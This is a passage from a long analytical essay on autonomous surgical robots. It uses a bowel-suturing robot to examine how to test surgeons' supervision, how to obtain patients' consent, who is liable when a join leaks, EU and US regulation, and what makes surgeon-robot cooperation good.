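The most direct test is to make the robot fail and see what the surgeon does. For the bowel-suturing robot, researchers could use animal tissue outside the body and introduce faults without warning. The robot might place a stitch too close to the edge, pull a thread too tight, or keep suturing after an instrument blocks the camera. They should also include corrections that look strange but are sound, because otherwise a surgeon who stops the robot whenever it does something unusual would get a perfect score.

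The researchers should report whether the surgeon noticed the problem, how long she took, whether stopping left the tissue safe, and whether she could finish the join. They should also have the robot work alone and surgeons sew alone on the same kind of tissue. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a supervised robot does better than either.

A short test can be misleading even if the surgeon does perfectly. As a rule of thumb, if she catches all of n planted errors, her true miss rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n (with 95% confidence). After 30 successes, she might still miss one error in ten. Showing that she misses fewer than one in a hundred would take about 300 planted errors without a miss. That is a lot for one surgeon, so researchers would probably have to pool results from many surgeons.

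Planted errors also come too often. Surgeons will stay alert if every fifth stitch has a fault, but they may not after supervising twenty flawless operations in a row. Spreading a few faults over long sessions is more realistic but makes the test slower and more expensive. Cho and colleagues stress that tests need realistic surgical conditions, because people behave differently when the stakes seem higher. Their experiment in the mock operating room suggests a compromise in which researchers compare displays in cheap office tests, then test the best one in a realistic room with surgeons who are tired, busy and talking to their team.

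### Signs of failed supervision

Between formal tests, a hospital can look for signs that a surgeon's supervision has become a formality:

- She approves plans within a few seconds, including plans that colleagues would reject.
- She never stops the robot, although reviewers of the recordings can point to moments when she should have.
- She looks at the tissue only briefly, or watches the robot's status display instead.
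- She cannot say what the robot will do next or which mode it is in.
- Nobody at the bedside knows who would do what if the robot stopped.

A surgeon who approves plans quickly and never stops the robot may still have control. She may be an expert reviewing simple plans, and the robot may never have gone wrong. Planting a few errors would test whether she is still paying attention.

### Remedies

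Slowing the robot down is the simplest way to give the surgeon more time, and it need not slow the whole operation. If the robot slowed from 5 to 1 mm/s for the last 10 mm of each approach to the tissue, each stitch would take 8 seconds longer, adding less than three minutes to a join of 20 stitches. The speed limit should be enforced by a mechanism separate from the software that steers the needle, since a fault in that software might otherwise override the limit.

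Pauses for approval give the surgeon time to think, but too many can reduce her to pressing a button whenever a light comes on. If the robot pauses for approval at every stitch and is nearly always right, she will soon learn to agree without thinking. It would be better for the robot to pause only before large corrections or when its measurements conflict.

Displays work best when the surgeon can check them against the patient's anatomy. In *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies*, neurosurgeons projected the outlines of structures from the scan into their view of the patient. They could compare these outlines with the edges of bone in 85 cases and with blood vessels on the surface of the brain in 242. Seeing that a drawn vessel lies beside the real one is more useful to a surgeon than a message that the system is 95% confident. A bowel-suturing robot could likewise mark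 its estimate of where the cut edge is.

Warnings can give the surgeon more time to respond. *Context-aware Monitoring in Robotic Surgery* (2019) describes software that recognises which step of a task is under way and checks whether the instruments are staying within safe limits for that step. When researchers simulated faults, the warning usually came early enough for someone to react before the failure. Failures tended to follow a long period outside the limits. A fault that causes damage immediately would leave no time to react.

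The robot can also request human help. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) states that continuously watching a robot and predicting its next action is a heavy burden for a person. The researchers therefore had a surgical robot estimate its own uncertainty while handling soft tissue, and hand over to a person when the estimate was high. This reduces how much the surgeon has to watch, but the surgeon still has to look out for errors the robot makes when its estimated uncertainty is low.

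Surgical teams can practise takeover itself in drills. *The robotic PIANO* cites a study in which 30 people practised emergency undocking over 12 cycles, removing the robot so that the team could reach the patient. The drill was feasible and improved the team's readiness, though the study did not show that patients benefit. A drill for the bowel-suturing robot could stop it with the needle halfway through the tissue and have the surgeon finish the join by hand while a colleague times her.

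## Informing the patient and settling who answers for harm

A patient who will be unconscious while a robot sews his bowel has to rely on what the surgeon tells him beforehand. If the join later leaks, the surgeon's explanation is also a record of who was supposed to do what.

### What consent should cover

Consent for any bowel operation covers the reason for it, the alternatives and the risk of a leak. A robot that does some of the sewing adds four subjects: which steps the robot performs, who can stop it, how much experience the surgeon has with it, and what nobody knows about it yet. In the bowel-suturing case, the surgeon might say something like this:

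> I will remove the diseased part of your bowel, and a robot will stitch the two ends together. I will check its plan, watch it work, and finish by hand if I have to stop it. It cannot measure blood supply, so I will check that myself. I have supervised it 12 times, and I sewed 20 joins by hand last year. Nobody has shown yet that patients have fewer leaks when the robot does the stitching. If you prefer, I will sew the whole join myself.

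The surgeon also has to avoid statements that are true but misleading. "I can stop the robot at any moment" is accurate if she has a working pedal, but it will reassure the patient too much if tests have shown that she reacts too slowly to catch a fast error. She could say instead that she can stop the robot but might not catch every mistake in time.

A surgeon may be liable for negligence if she fails to disclose the risks of using the robot or withholds information about her skill at operating it, according to *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022).

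### Whether surgeons should disclose their experience

Most writers whom Haltaufderheide and colleagues reviewed think surgeons should tell patients how much experience they have with a robot. The main reason is respect for the patient's autonomy, since early operations carry more risk than later ones. The review puts basic proficiency at roughly 5 to 20 cases, and the whole learning curve at up to 100 to 250 for some procedures. Hospitals often let surgeons operate independently after far fewer cases, so patients cannot assume that a surgeon with the hospital's permission is proficient.

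Patients also seem to want the information. In *Robotic surgery*, a survey of public attitudes, more people ranked the surgeon's experience first than any of the other four factors (83 of 216).

Haltaufderheide and colleagues raise several objections to a duty for surgeons to disclose their experience with a robot. Results vary with experience throughout medicine, and doctors do not usually tell patients how many cases they have done, so a special rule for robots looks like a double standard. Doctors' accounts of their own experience can also be wrong. It is unclear whether the duty would apply to a surgeon who knows the robot well but is moving to a harder operation. A surgeon new to a robot may not know all its risks, in which case her disclosure might not help the patient much.

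The charge of a double standard is weaker when the robot works by itself. A patient can reasonably assume that an experienced bowel surgeon sews well, but supervising a sewing robot is a different skill, so the patient can't reasonably assume the surgeon does that well too. The last objection is a good reason to add information about the robot's risks from other sources, such as the manufacturer or a more experienced colleague, but it doesn't justify hiding the surgeon's inexperience.

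However, a surgeon can mislead patients by telling them only how many robotic joins she has supervised. She may have supervised 200 but not sewn one by hand for two years, and she would have to sew by hand if the robot stopped. She should therefore also tell them when she last sewed one by hand and who would help her if she had difficulty.

The surgeon should also tell the patient if she is using the robot partly for practice. Haltaufderheide and colleagues report the surgeon Peter Angelos's argument that a robotic operation may sometimes benefit only the surgeon, when the patient could do equally well with a manual one. A patient might agree to this, but he has to be told about it first.

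### What patients want to know

For *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, Wu, Varnado and colleagues (2026) interviewed 50 people who had undergone surgery at the same US centre, Vanderbilt University Medical Center. The video interviews, held between April and July 2025, typically lasted 45 to 60 minutes. Twenty-three people had undergone robot-assisted surgery and 19 had not. The other eight did not know, which suggests that telling patients about a robot does not ensure that they understand or remember it.

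Of the 50 participants, 56% were highly willing to have surgery with a semi-autonomous robot, but willingness depended on what the robot would control. Either 43% or 46% (the article gives both figures) were highly willing to let it control the instruments, compared with 14% for decisions that could leave them disabled. All participants expected the surgeon to be physically present, even if the robot did the work.

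The participants also chose from a list the information they would need before deciding:

| Information | Share who wanted it |
|---|---|
| How the team will use the robot | 98% |
| The risk of unexpected complications | 88% |
| The team's experience with robot-assisted surgery | 86% |
| Evidence that semi-autonomous robots work | 78% |
| How autonomous the robot will be | 74% |
| How the surgeon will deal with a robot failure | 74% |
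| How often this robot has performed the operation | 70% |
| The limits of what the robot can do | 60% |
| Payments by the surgeon or hospital to the robot's maker | 22% |

Some participants compared the robot to a trainee, whose part in an operation they would also expect the surgeon to disclose. The comparison is useful because it makes the robot's role, record and supervision relevant to disclosure. Participants also worried that surgeons who relied on robots might lose the skill to finish an operation without them.

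These figures are weak evidence of how many patients would accept such a robot. The researchers contacted 572 people to obtain 50 interviews, so the participants may have been unusually interested in the subject. Interviewers also described several benefits of semi-autonomous robots at the start, and no participant was facing an operation. The list of information participants wanted is more useful, but a surgeon should not leave out a topic just because some of them didn't ask about it. Only 60% asked about the robot's limits, but a patient who does not know that the robot cannot sense blood supply has little idea of what they are accepting.

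The unanimous wish for a surgeon in the room also conflicts with one of the benefits participants saw in these robots, better access to surgery where surgeons are scarce. A hospital that planned to have a surgeon supervise from another city would have to tell patients explicitly, since they would probably assume the surgeon would be in the room.

### What experts expect from a robot that does not exist

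İnam, Kahvecioğlu and Okay (2026), in *Multidisciplinary Expert Perspectives on a Conceptual Autonomous Mini Surgical Robot*, asked ten health professionals and engineers about a proposed gynaecological robot. It would enter the womb through the cervix and either navigate on its own to a polyp and remove it, or place an implant to block a fallopian tube. A physician would watch throughout, could pause, redirect or withdraw the robot, and would have to approve every irreversible step, such as cutting tissue.

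The experts liked the idea but wanted continuous supervision by a physician, thorough testing and clear rules. One gynaecologist expected that deciding who was responsible for a complication could become a major ethical and legal problem.

The experts' agreement on supervision is unsurprising, because the researchers had described a supervised robot to them. Nobody had built a prototype. The researchers recruited the experts through their professional networks, interviewed them for about 20 minutes on average, and reconstructed the quotations from written notes. The text mentions two anaesthesiologists among the ten experts, but the table of participants lists none. No patients took part, although both procedures are intimate and one permanently prevents pregnancy.

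Requiring the surgeon's approval before irreversible steps is still useful because it focuses their attention on the moments when a mistake would matter most. It suits removing a polyp, which involves few such steps, better than sewing a row of 20 stitches.

### Who answers when the join leaks

Suppose the patient consents and the operation seems to go well, but five days later the join leaks. He needs a second operation and several weeks in hospital. The recording shows that the tissue shifted before the ninth stitch and the robot moved the stitch 4 mm, into tissue with a poor blood supply. The correction appeared on the surgeon's screen half a second before the needle went in.

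People who ask who is responsible for this may mean three different things:

- **Blame:** who acted badly and deserves criticism?
- **Liability:** who has to compensate the patient?
- **The duty to explain:** who has to tell him what happened and what they will do about it?

The answers can differ. For example, a company may have to pay for a defect even if all its engineers worked carefully, and a surgeon who did nothing wrong still owes her patient an explanation. Each party could have contributed to this leak in its own way:

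| Party | Possible grounds for blame | Usual basis for a legal claim | What it should explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | She approved the plan without checking the tissue, or ignored a correction that she had time to judge | Malpractice | Why she chose the robot, and what she saw and did |
| Hospital | It trained her poorly, or ignored earlier problems with the robot | Negligence by the hospital or its staff | How it prepared her and checked the robot |
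| Maker | It let the robot make large corrections without approval, or described its limits badly | Product liability | What the robot recorded, and why it moved the stitch |
| Software developer | It tested the program only on healthy bowel | Product liability, or a claim by the maker | What the program can recognise, and where it fails |

In this case, the surgeon can hardly be blamed for the correction itself. If she needs 1.7 seconds to notice, decide and stop the robot, as in the earlier time budget, half a second was not enough. But investigators would also have to examine what she did before the correction. If she knew that the robot could move a stitch by 4 mm without her approval, and that a section of the bowel had a poor blood supply, she should have stitched that section by hand.

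The maker might bear more of the blame, since it chose the limit on corrections and the half-second display. If its engineers knew from their tests that surgeons could not react in time, they had a good reason to make the robot wait. The developer might share the blame if it told the maker that the program recognised damaged tissue when it did not. If surgeons had complained to the hospital about sudden corrections, the hospital should have acted before this patient arrived.

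### Turning a leak into a legal claim

Legal claims tend to depend on whether the surgeon made a mistake or the product failed. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues write that attention usually turns to the maker when a surgical robot breaks down, but that the burden shifts almost automatically to the surgeon when a patient is injured and nobody reports a breakdown.

This division does not fit the ninth stitch well. No part broke and the software ran as designed, so a hospital might not report a malfunction. The surgeon made no slip either. Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues give two similar examples. In one, the robot performs the harmful action after the doctor has chosen the task, and in the other, the doctor performs it along a path the robot has chosen.

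*In the Hands of a Robot*, a review of the legal questions, points out that the surgeon, the hospital and the maker share legal responsibility, so each has a reason to blame the others. Courts have so far mostly treated robots as surgeons' tools and expected surgeons to check what a robot proposes to do. This approach is reasonable for a da Vinci and for a plan that the surgeon has several minutes to study, but it would be unfair for a correction that she had half a second to judge.

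The American "learned intermediary" doctrine can also move liability towards the surgeon. It gives a device's maker some protection against a patient's claims if the maker has adequately informed the doctor about the device's risks. The doctrine assumes that the doctor can use this information to protect the patient. A warning that "the robot may adjust stitches automatically" would do little for this patient, because the surgeon could not act on it in time.

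To reduce such disputes, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues propose "Robo-Terms", modelled on Incoterms, the standard terms traders use to divide the costs and risks of shipping goods. A hospital and a maker might agree, for instance, that the maker is responsible for every correction the surgeon did not approve. This could settle disputes between them quickly, but it should not limit whom the patient can sue, since the patient took no part in negotiating it.

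### Does the surgeon take the blame for the machine?

Madeleine Elish, an automation researcher, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who absorbs the blame when a complex automated system fails. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the people inside the car, a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by putting the blame on the person nearest to the system.

*Autonomous surgical robotic systems and the liability dilemma* (Jamjoom, Jamjoom et al., 2022) reports a 2020 survey of how people assign blame in surgery. The 2,191 respondents, from 78 countries, read five short stories in which a patient came to harm and decided whether the surgeon, the robot's maker, the hospital or somebody else was most responsible in each.

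The third story is closest to the bowel-suturing case. A surgeon correctly programs a robot to insert screws into a patient's spine and supervises it. The robot puts a screw in the wrong place, and the patient cannot move his legs. Most respondents (63.4%) held the robot's maker most responsible.

Opinion was more divided about robots with greater autonomy. In the fourth story, a surgeon recommends a hip replacement and supervises a robot that performs it as planned, but the patient ends up in more pain. The surgeon received 45.6% of the votes, the largest share. In the fifth story, a robot that has invented a treatment for pancreatic cancer fails to manage a complication. The maker received 36.7%, the surgeon 33.4% and the hospital 23.3%.

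Jamjoom and colleagues conclude that people blame surgeons even for decisions in which they had no role, which supports Elish's worry. However, the stories do not test this cleanly, because they differ in more than the robot's autonomy. Respondents may have blamed the surgeon in the fourth story for recommending an operation that left the patient worse off, and the surgeon in the fifth referred the patient for the robotic procedure. The respondents were also unrepresentative, since they came through social media or a website that paid them a dollar each.

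The third story is evidence against the worry, at least where the facts are clear. In it, an investigation had cleared the surgeon's programming, and most people placed the blame elsewhere. Similarly, in *Robotic surgery*, 61.8% blamed the manufacturer for a freak malfunction outside the doctor's control. Real patients and journalists rarely start with such a clear account. Without a recording of the ninth stitch, they would know only that a surgeon was in charge and that the patient nearly died.

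The two surveys differ on who is more likely to blame surgeons. In the study by Jamjoom and colleagues, people who worked in healthcare were more likely than others to blame the surgeon, while in *Robotic surgery* people outside medicine blamed doctors more often. A surgeon therefore cannot assume that her colleagues will judge her more or less kindly than the public would.

*A human in the loop in surgery automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) argues that surgeons' oversight increases as their own part in the operation shrinks, and warns against putting a disproportionate share of responsibility on one party. Surgeons may seem more responsible for supervision as a robot does more of the work, but more time spent supervising does not mean more power to prevent harm, as the half-second correction shows.

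### Does autonomy create a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a 2004 article about machines that learn. He thought society would have to either give up such machines or accept that nobody would be responsible for some of what they did.

Ranisch and Haltaufderheide, in *Verantwortungslose Maschinen* ("Machines Without Responsibility"), apply the argument to surgery. They set three conditions for a gap:

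1. The machine has functional autonomy.
2. It causes the outcome through that autonomy.
3. It is not fully under human control in the relevant respect.

Harm from a broken robot arm does not qualify, because it comes from a technical failure rather than a choice the software made. Harm from misuse does not qualify either, because a person caused it.

In one example, a robot has learned to compensate for a patient's breathing while it removes a tumour near large blood vessels. It chooses the timing, size and direction of each movement. Nobody can predict these movements, and the surgeon cannot correct them. If the robot injures an artery, the surgeon, the manufacturer and the programmers all lacked the control that blame requires. The robot cannot be blamed either, because it is not a moral agent.

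They reject three ways of filling the responsibility gap. Punishing the robot would make little sense, and they compare it to the medieval practice of putting animals on trial. Blaming one person is often unfair because many people contribute to a system. One firm builds the robot, another installs it, and others supply the software and the data. People also tend to blame whoever is closest to the harm. Blaming the whole group divides responsibility among so many people that none of them may feel bound to act on it.

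Their own solution is for the doctor to take responsibility as part of her professional role, as parents do when they apologise for something their child has broken. They adopt two conditions from the philosopher Maximilian Kiener, that the person must be close to the event in time and place and must have a relevant part in how it came about. The surgeon meets both, since she is with the patient and chose to treat him with the robot, whereas a programmer may meet only the second.

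Taking responsibility in this sense does not make the surgeon guilty or legally liable. She should apologise, help find out what happened, care for the patient, try to prevent it from happening again and tell her profession about the error. People can blame her if she shrugs and walks out of the operating room, even though they cannot blame her for what the robot did.

This is a good account of the duty to explain, but it leaves the gap in blame open, as Ranisch and Haltaufderheide accept. It is also weak in practice, because the surgeon cannot explain why the robot moved the ninth stitch unless the maker gives her the data. If she has to face the patient alone while the maker keeps silent, a duty meant to help him could make her the crumple zone after all. The maker and the hospital should therefore have to help her explain.

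Some philosophers, including Daniel Tigard, doubt that real gaps in blame exist at all. In the example of the tumour, several people decided to use a robot whose movements nobody could predict or correct. If they decided carelessly, they are to blame for that decision, even though none of them controlled the movement that cut the artery and the robot's autonomy makes their responsibility harder to trace.

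A responsibility gap remains if they decided carefully and the robot then made an error that no reasonable test would have revealed. Autonomy can create such a gap, but it is narrower than Matthias's dilemma suggests, because other people can still compensate the patient and explain the harm.

A hospital should also be slow to accept claims that such a gap exists. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide note that companies sometimes use the idea strategically to avoid responsibility for systems that people were supposed to control. The maker in the bowel-suturing case could say that nobody could have foreseen the ninth stitch, but it would have to show that its tests included bowel with a poor blood supply and that it had a good reason to allow corrections of 4 mm.

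### European rules at the end of 2026

Article 14 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act comes close to making meaningful human control a legal requirement. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include artificial intelligence in medical devices that need an independent assessment before sale. Makers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the supervisor must be able to:

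- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on it
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output, or decide not to use it
- stop it in a safe state.

Another article requires hospitals and other users to choose supervisors with the necessary competence, training and authority. Together, these rules cover most of the criterion. But Article 14 does not specify how much time a supervisor needs, so a manufacturer and a regulator could disagree about whether a half-second warning allows effective oversight.

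These duties do not yet apply to surgical robots. The Act originally set August 2027 as the date for medical devices. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to August 2028 for artificial intelligence in regulated products such as medical devices.

Until then, the main safety law for these robots is the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. The maker must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, reduce the risk of user error as far as possible, and keep monitoring the device after sale. It must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within 10 days if a patient has died. Unlike Article 14, the regulation does not include a general right to override a device.

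The new Product Liability Directive changes who can be made to pay for harm caused by products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive still covers older products. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless.

The directive treats software as a product. The patient with the leak could therefore claim against the robot's maker and, if the program was defective, against its developer. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that his claim is likely true.

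This closes much of the gap in compensation, but a company can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. That defence applies to errors that no reasonable test would have revealed, so a patient might go uncompensated when nobody is to blame. Countries may remove the defence under certain conditions. National law still governs claims against surgeons and hospitals, and it usually requires proof of fault.

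### American practice at the end of 2026

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 14 for medical devices. The FDA considers the surgeon's role when it reviews a device's intended use, instructions and usability tests. Its 2016 guidance on human factors recommends at least 15 participants from each user group in the final test. Fifteen people can be enough to reveal a confusing screen, but they are too few to show that surgeons rarely miss errors. Even if all 15 caught one planted error each, the true miss rate could still be about 20%.

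The FDA can also accept a maker's plan for some future software changes, which lets the maker update the program within agreed limits without a new application. Before seeking consent, the surgeon should therefore know whether her experience, and the evidence she describes to the patient, come from the current version.

How the FDA authorized a device can affect a patient's claim against its maker. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court barred many state-law claims against makers of devices that have premarket approval, the FDA's strictest route to market. Makers of devices cleared through the 510(k) route generally lack this protection. If future robots need premarket approval because they are more autonomous, their makers may face closer review before sale but fewer lawsuits afterwards. The surgeon and the hospital could then be the easiest parties for patients to sue.

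## Judging whether the cooperation is good

A surgeon can control a robot and still work badly with it. She may always be able to stop it in time, but spend half the operation arranging the patient's tissue to suit its camera. Writers on surgical robots say much more about control than about what makes cooperation good.

Haltaufderheide and colleagues searched eight databases in January 2023 for publications on the ethics of robot-assisted surgery. They found 1,723 records, or 955 without duplicates. They rejected 795 based on their titles and abstracts, read the other 160 in full, and kept 66, published between 2000 and 2022. They gave more weight to the 21 that were peer-reviewed and had substantial content.

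They sort the debate into seven themes, including harms and benefits, responsibility and control, training, and justice. They discuss cooperation with the machine alongside the relationship between patients and professionals rather than as a separate theme, and report that "positive notions of cooperation remain rather unclear" and seldom go beyond ideas connected with meaningful control.

Part of this result may come from how they searched. In PubMed, a record had to contain a term for surgery, a term for robots, and a word beginning with "ethic" or "moral", so the search could have missed studies that describe good cooperation between surgical teams and robots without using either kind of ethical term. They also left out papers that discussed only hypothetical robots, such as fully autonomous ones, although cooperation becomes more pressing as robots do more. The review is therefore good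 evidence that the ethical literature on existing surgical robots lacks a positive account of cooperation, but weaker evidence that no such account exists elsewhere.

### Why positive accounts are thin

Many writers place forms of cooperation on a continuum according to how much the surgeon and the robot each do. This doesn't show how well they work together, because a robot that steadies the needle on the surgeon's path can be at the same point on the continuum as one that keeps pulling the needle off that path.

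Writers have also concentrated on forms of cooperation to avoid, which is understandable because people who disagree about ideal teamwork can often agree that a particular arrangement is bad. But a surgeon and a robot could avoid all of these forms and still interfere with each other's work.

Many writers regard the robot as a tool. A surgeon can use a scalpel well or badly, but she does not cooperate with it. If a robot is a tool in the same sense, there is no cooperation to assess.

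### Forms of cooperation to avoid

The clearest warning in the literature is against instrumentalisation, which reduces people from setting goals to keeping a machine working. Haltaufderheide and colleagues trace the idea to a 2018 article by Michael Decker on technical decisions in hospitals.

A surgeon supervising the bowel-suturing robot might spend much of her time wiping its camera, replacing its markers and holding the bowel in the camera's view. None of these tasks is degrading in itself, and human assistants have long held tissue for surgeons. The problem arises if she can no longer decide what the work is for. Suppose the patient becomes unstable and she wants a quick, temporary solution instead of a perfect join. She is helping the robot for her own purposes if she can change course, but she has become its assistant if the hospital's rules oblige her to keep it running until it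 has finished.

The philosopher John Sullins, in *Ethical trust in the context of robot assisted surgery*, describes a related danger that affects whole hospitals. He calls it "reverse adaptation" (Haltaufderheide and colleagues call it "reverse adoption"), meaning that people change important social norms and practices to suit a technology's limitations, instead of making designers fit the technology to people's lives. He expects some of this with surgical robots, because a hospital that has bought an expensive machine will want to use it.

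One of Sullins's examples is thyroid removal. The traditional operation leaves a large scar at the bottom of the neck. With a robot, the surgeon can make the opening lower down, where the scar is easier to live with, but serious complications may be slightly more common. Sullins suspects that surgeons adopted the technique partly because robots had made it possible, manufacturers were looking for a market, and patients wanted a less visible scar, and not simply because they thought it was better. The patients' preference is a good reason if they know about the risk, so the example is less clear-cut than it first appears.

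Adapting to a machine can also protect patients. For example, a hospital might work around a limitation of the robot by letting it sew only after a separate test has shown a good blood supply. But if surgeons removed a few extra centimetres of healthy bowel to make the ends fit the robot's clamps, the patient would be worse off because of the robot's limitation. An assessor should therefore ask who benefits from each change.

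Haltaufderheide and colleagues also credit Sullins with the concern that the burden of proof may shift when a surgeon wants to depart from the machine's advice. A small calculation shows how this could affect her. Let p be the probability, in her judgement, that the robot's next stitch is bad. Let L be the harm if she lets a bad stitch through and D the harm if she interrupts a good one. Considering only the patient, she should step in when

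p × L > (1 − p) × D

If L is 20 and D is 1, she should step in whenever p is above 1 in 21, or about 5%. Now suppose that the hospital requires a written justification each time she overrules the robot, but never when she agrees with it. If she counts that burden as a cost of 4, she will step in only when

p × L > (1 − p) × D + 4

which requires p to be above 5 in 21, or about 24%. A surgeon who thinks there is a 15% chance that the stitch is bad would stop the robot under the first rule and let it continue under the second. The numbers are invented, but the effect is realistic, and an inspection of the screen and the stop pedal would not reveal it. The hospital could reduce the imbalance by asking for reasons in a random sample of cases, including some in which she agreed with the robot.

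### Is the robot a tool or a mediator?

Spillman and Sade (2014) state the tool view in *I, Robotic Surgeon*. They apply the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's fiction to surgery, on the understanding that "the autonomy resides in the surgeon". They conclude that robotic surgery should follow the same principles of medical education and ethics as any other surgery.

This view keeps responsibility with a person and describes a teleoperated robot reasonably well. Its supporters mostly compare the robot's benefits and risks with those of other techniques and expect few new ethical questions. Haltaufderheide and colleagues think the view may suit devices with little functional autonomy but becomes inadequate as that autonomy increases.

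The main alternative is the relational view, which focuses on how the robot changes interactions between the people around it. *What makes AI 'intelligent' and 'caring'?* (De Togni, Erikainen and colleagues, 2021) describes the da Vinci robot as a "physical mediator" between surgeon and patient. The robot touches the patient's tissue throughout the operation, and the surgeon works on the patient through it. She relies on it for precision, and its work depends on her knowledge and movements.

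They give another example from surgery on the vocal cords. With an experimental device, the surgeon moves a stylus across a tablet that shows a magnified live picture, and the device steers a laser beam to match. The tablet can also show how deep the cut is. The surgeon decides where to cut, but she relies largely on the device for information about the cut.

De Togni and colleagues write that the surgeon can feel pressure and force from the da Vinci's instruments, but da Vinci surgeons had to judge force largely by eye until 2024. *Humanization of Surgical Care in the Robotic Age* (Zimmitti, Portinaio and colleagues, 2026) still describes true touch feedback as limited. De Togni and colleagues' broader argument holds despite this, because a robot that takes away the sense of touch also changes the surgeon's contact with the patient.

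A more serious problem for an assessor is that mutual dependence can be good or bad. A surgeon and a robot depend on each other both when they work together smoothly and when each keeps having to correct the other. An assessor who takes the relational view therefore knows to examine the relationship but still has no standard for judging it.

Haltaufderheide and colleagues suggest treating the two views as complementary and choosing between them according to the purpose, without trying to settle what a robot is. Zimmitti and colleagues do something like this when they treat technology as an active mediator that affects trust and communication, but also want patients to understand clearly that robots are instruments under the surgeon's control. Both descriptions are useful for a da Vinci robot, but the second will need revising for a robot that plans and sutures by itself.

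### Setting goals and keeping skills

The simplest positive standard is the opposite of instrumentalisation. Cooperation is good when it preserves people's power to set the goals. In surgery, those goals come partly from the patient. He may have said before the operation that he would rather have a temporary stoma, an opening in the abdomen through which waste leaves the body, than a bowel join with a high risk of leaking. The surgeon has to take that preference into account during the operation, so she should be able to change or stop the robot's task if the tissue is worse than expected.

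Good cooperation requires that the surgeon be able to set the robot's goals, but that is not enough. A surgeon might be free to set any goal and still have to spend five minutes in menus communicating it to the robot. Much of this requirement is also already part of human control, since a person who cannot stop or redirect a machine does not set its goals.

Cooperation can also be judged by how the work affects the surgeon over time. Sullins draws on the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who thinks that good work involves more than technical efficiency because it also develops the skills and moral judgement of the people who do it. Sullins imagines a surgeon who operates remotely on one patient after another and never sees how any of them benefit. She might control every operation completely, but she would miss much of what makes the work good.

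One objection is that patients need successful operations more than they need excellent surgeons, so if a machine gets better results, it hardly matters that a surgeon lost the chance to become good at suturing. Coeckelbergh replies that a technology is only better if its social and ethical results are better too. This reply is persuasive when the medical results are similar, but much less so when they differ, because few patients would accept a higher risk of a leak for the sake of their surgeon's character.

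A more practical reason to preserve skill is that the surgeon may have to take over. But Haltaufderheide and colleagues warn that surgeons could face conflicting duties if they must both gain enough experience with robots and keep up their traditional skills. Suppose a surgeon needs 40 robotic joins a year to stay proficient with the robot and 15 by hand to stay proficient without it. If she performs only 50 joins a year, she cannot do both. The hospital would have to concentrate the operations among fewer surgeons, provide simulated practice, or keep a colleague available who still sews by hand.

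Coeckelbergh also accepts that machines need not make work worse. A surgeon who spends less time perfecting her stitching could spend more time learning to talk with frightened patients.

### What philosophers mean by acting together

The philosopher Michael Bratman set out a demanding standard in *Shared Cooperative Activity* (1992). In his account, people who cooperate fully meet three conditions:

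1. Each tries to respond to the other's intentions and actions, knowing that the other is trying to do the same.
2. Each is committed to the joint activity, though perhaps for different reasons.
3. Each is committed to supporting the other's efforts to play their part.

Their detailed plans must also fit together. If two people intend to paint a house together, but one plans to paint it all red and the other all blue, their shared aim is not enough. The third condition excludes people who coordinate but would not help each other. For example, two singers might perform a duet perfectly even though neither would help if the other forgot her part.

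A robot cannot literally meet these conditions, because it has no commitments and does not know that the surgeon is trying to respond to it. Strictly applied, Bratman's account implies that a surgeon can cooperate with a nurse but never with a robot.

His conditions can still suggest what to look for in a robot's behaviour. When the surgeon moves one stitch, the robot should adjust the stitches next to it to keep the spacing suitable. If she intends to sew the last two stitches by hand, the robot should leave her enough room. If she has difficulty with one of them, the robot could hold the tissue steady.

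The robot's lack of commitment still matters. A good human assistant who sees an unfamiliar problem will try to help because she wants the operation to succeed, whereas a robot will help only in ways that its design or training makes possible. Even if the robot has supported a surgeon in ten situations, she should not assume that it will support her in a new one.

### What engineers ask of a "team player"

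In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (2004), Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues start from the needs of people who work with automation and identify four basic requirements for joint activity. The partners must have a "basic compact", an often unspoken agreement to work together and prevent coordination from breaking down. They must also be able to predict each other, be able to redirect each other, and have common ground, which means sharing enough knowledge and assumptions to understand each other.

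An assessor could turn these requirements into tests for the bowel-suturing robot:

| Requirement | What it could mean for the robot | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Basic compact | It warns the surgeon before it reaches the limit of what it can handle | Make its view of the tissue gradually worse, and see how early the warning comes |
| Predictability | The surgeon can tell what it will do next | Pause it at random moments and ask her |
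| Directability | She can change one stitch without losing the rest of the plan | Ask her to move a stitch, and time how long it takes |
| Common ground | She and the robot work from the same information about the tissue | Have her mark a damaged area, and check whether the plan avoids it |

These requirements are more useful than Bratman's conditions for judging a particular machine, because most of them do not depend on whether the robot has intentions. Some overlap with control, since a surgeon who cannot predict or redirect a robot probably does not control it. But Klein and colleagues also want machines to help manage people's attention and to keep the effort of coordination low. A robot that sounded an alarm at every stitch might leave the surgeon in control but constantly distract her.

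The requirements can also conflict. A robot that learns each surgeon's habits may need fewer instructions, but its behaviour will change from month to month, which makes it harder to predict. Klein and colleagues do not say how much predictability a surgical team should give up for convenience, and the answer probably depends on how much harm unexpected behaviour could do.

### The dispute over calling machines teammates

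The view that machines should be team players can lead people to call them teammates, and some writers on surgery come close to doing so. De Togni and colleagues discuss integrating "robot surgeons" into surgical teams, and one article reviewed by Haltaufderheide and colleagues calls the robot a "new player" in the operating theatre.

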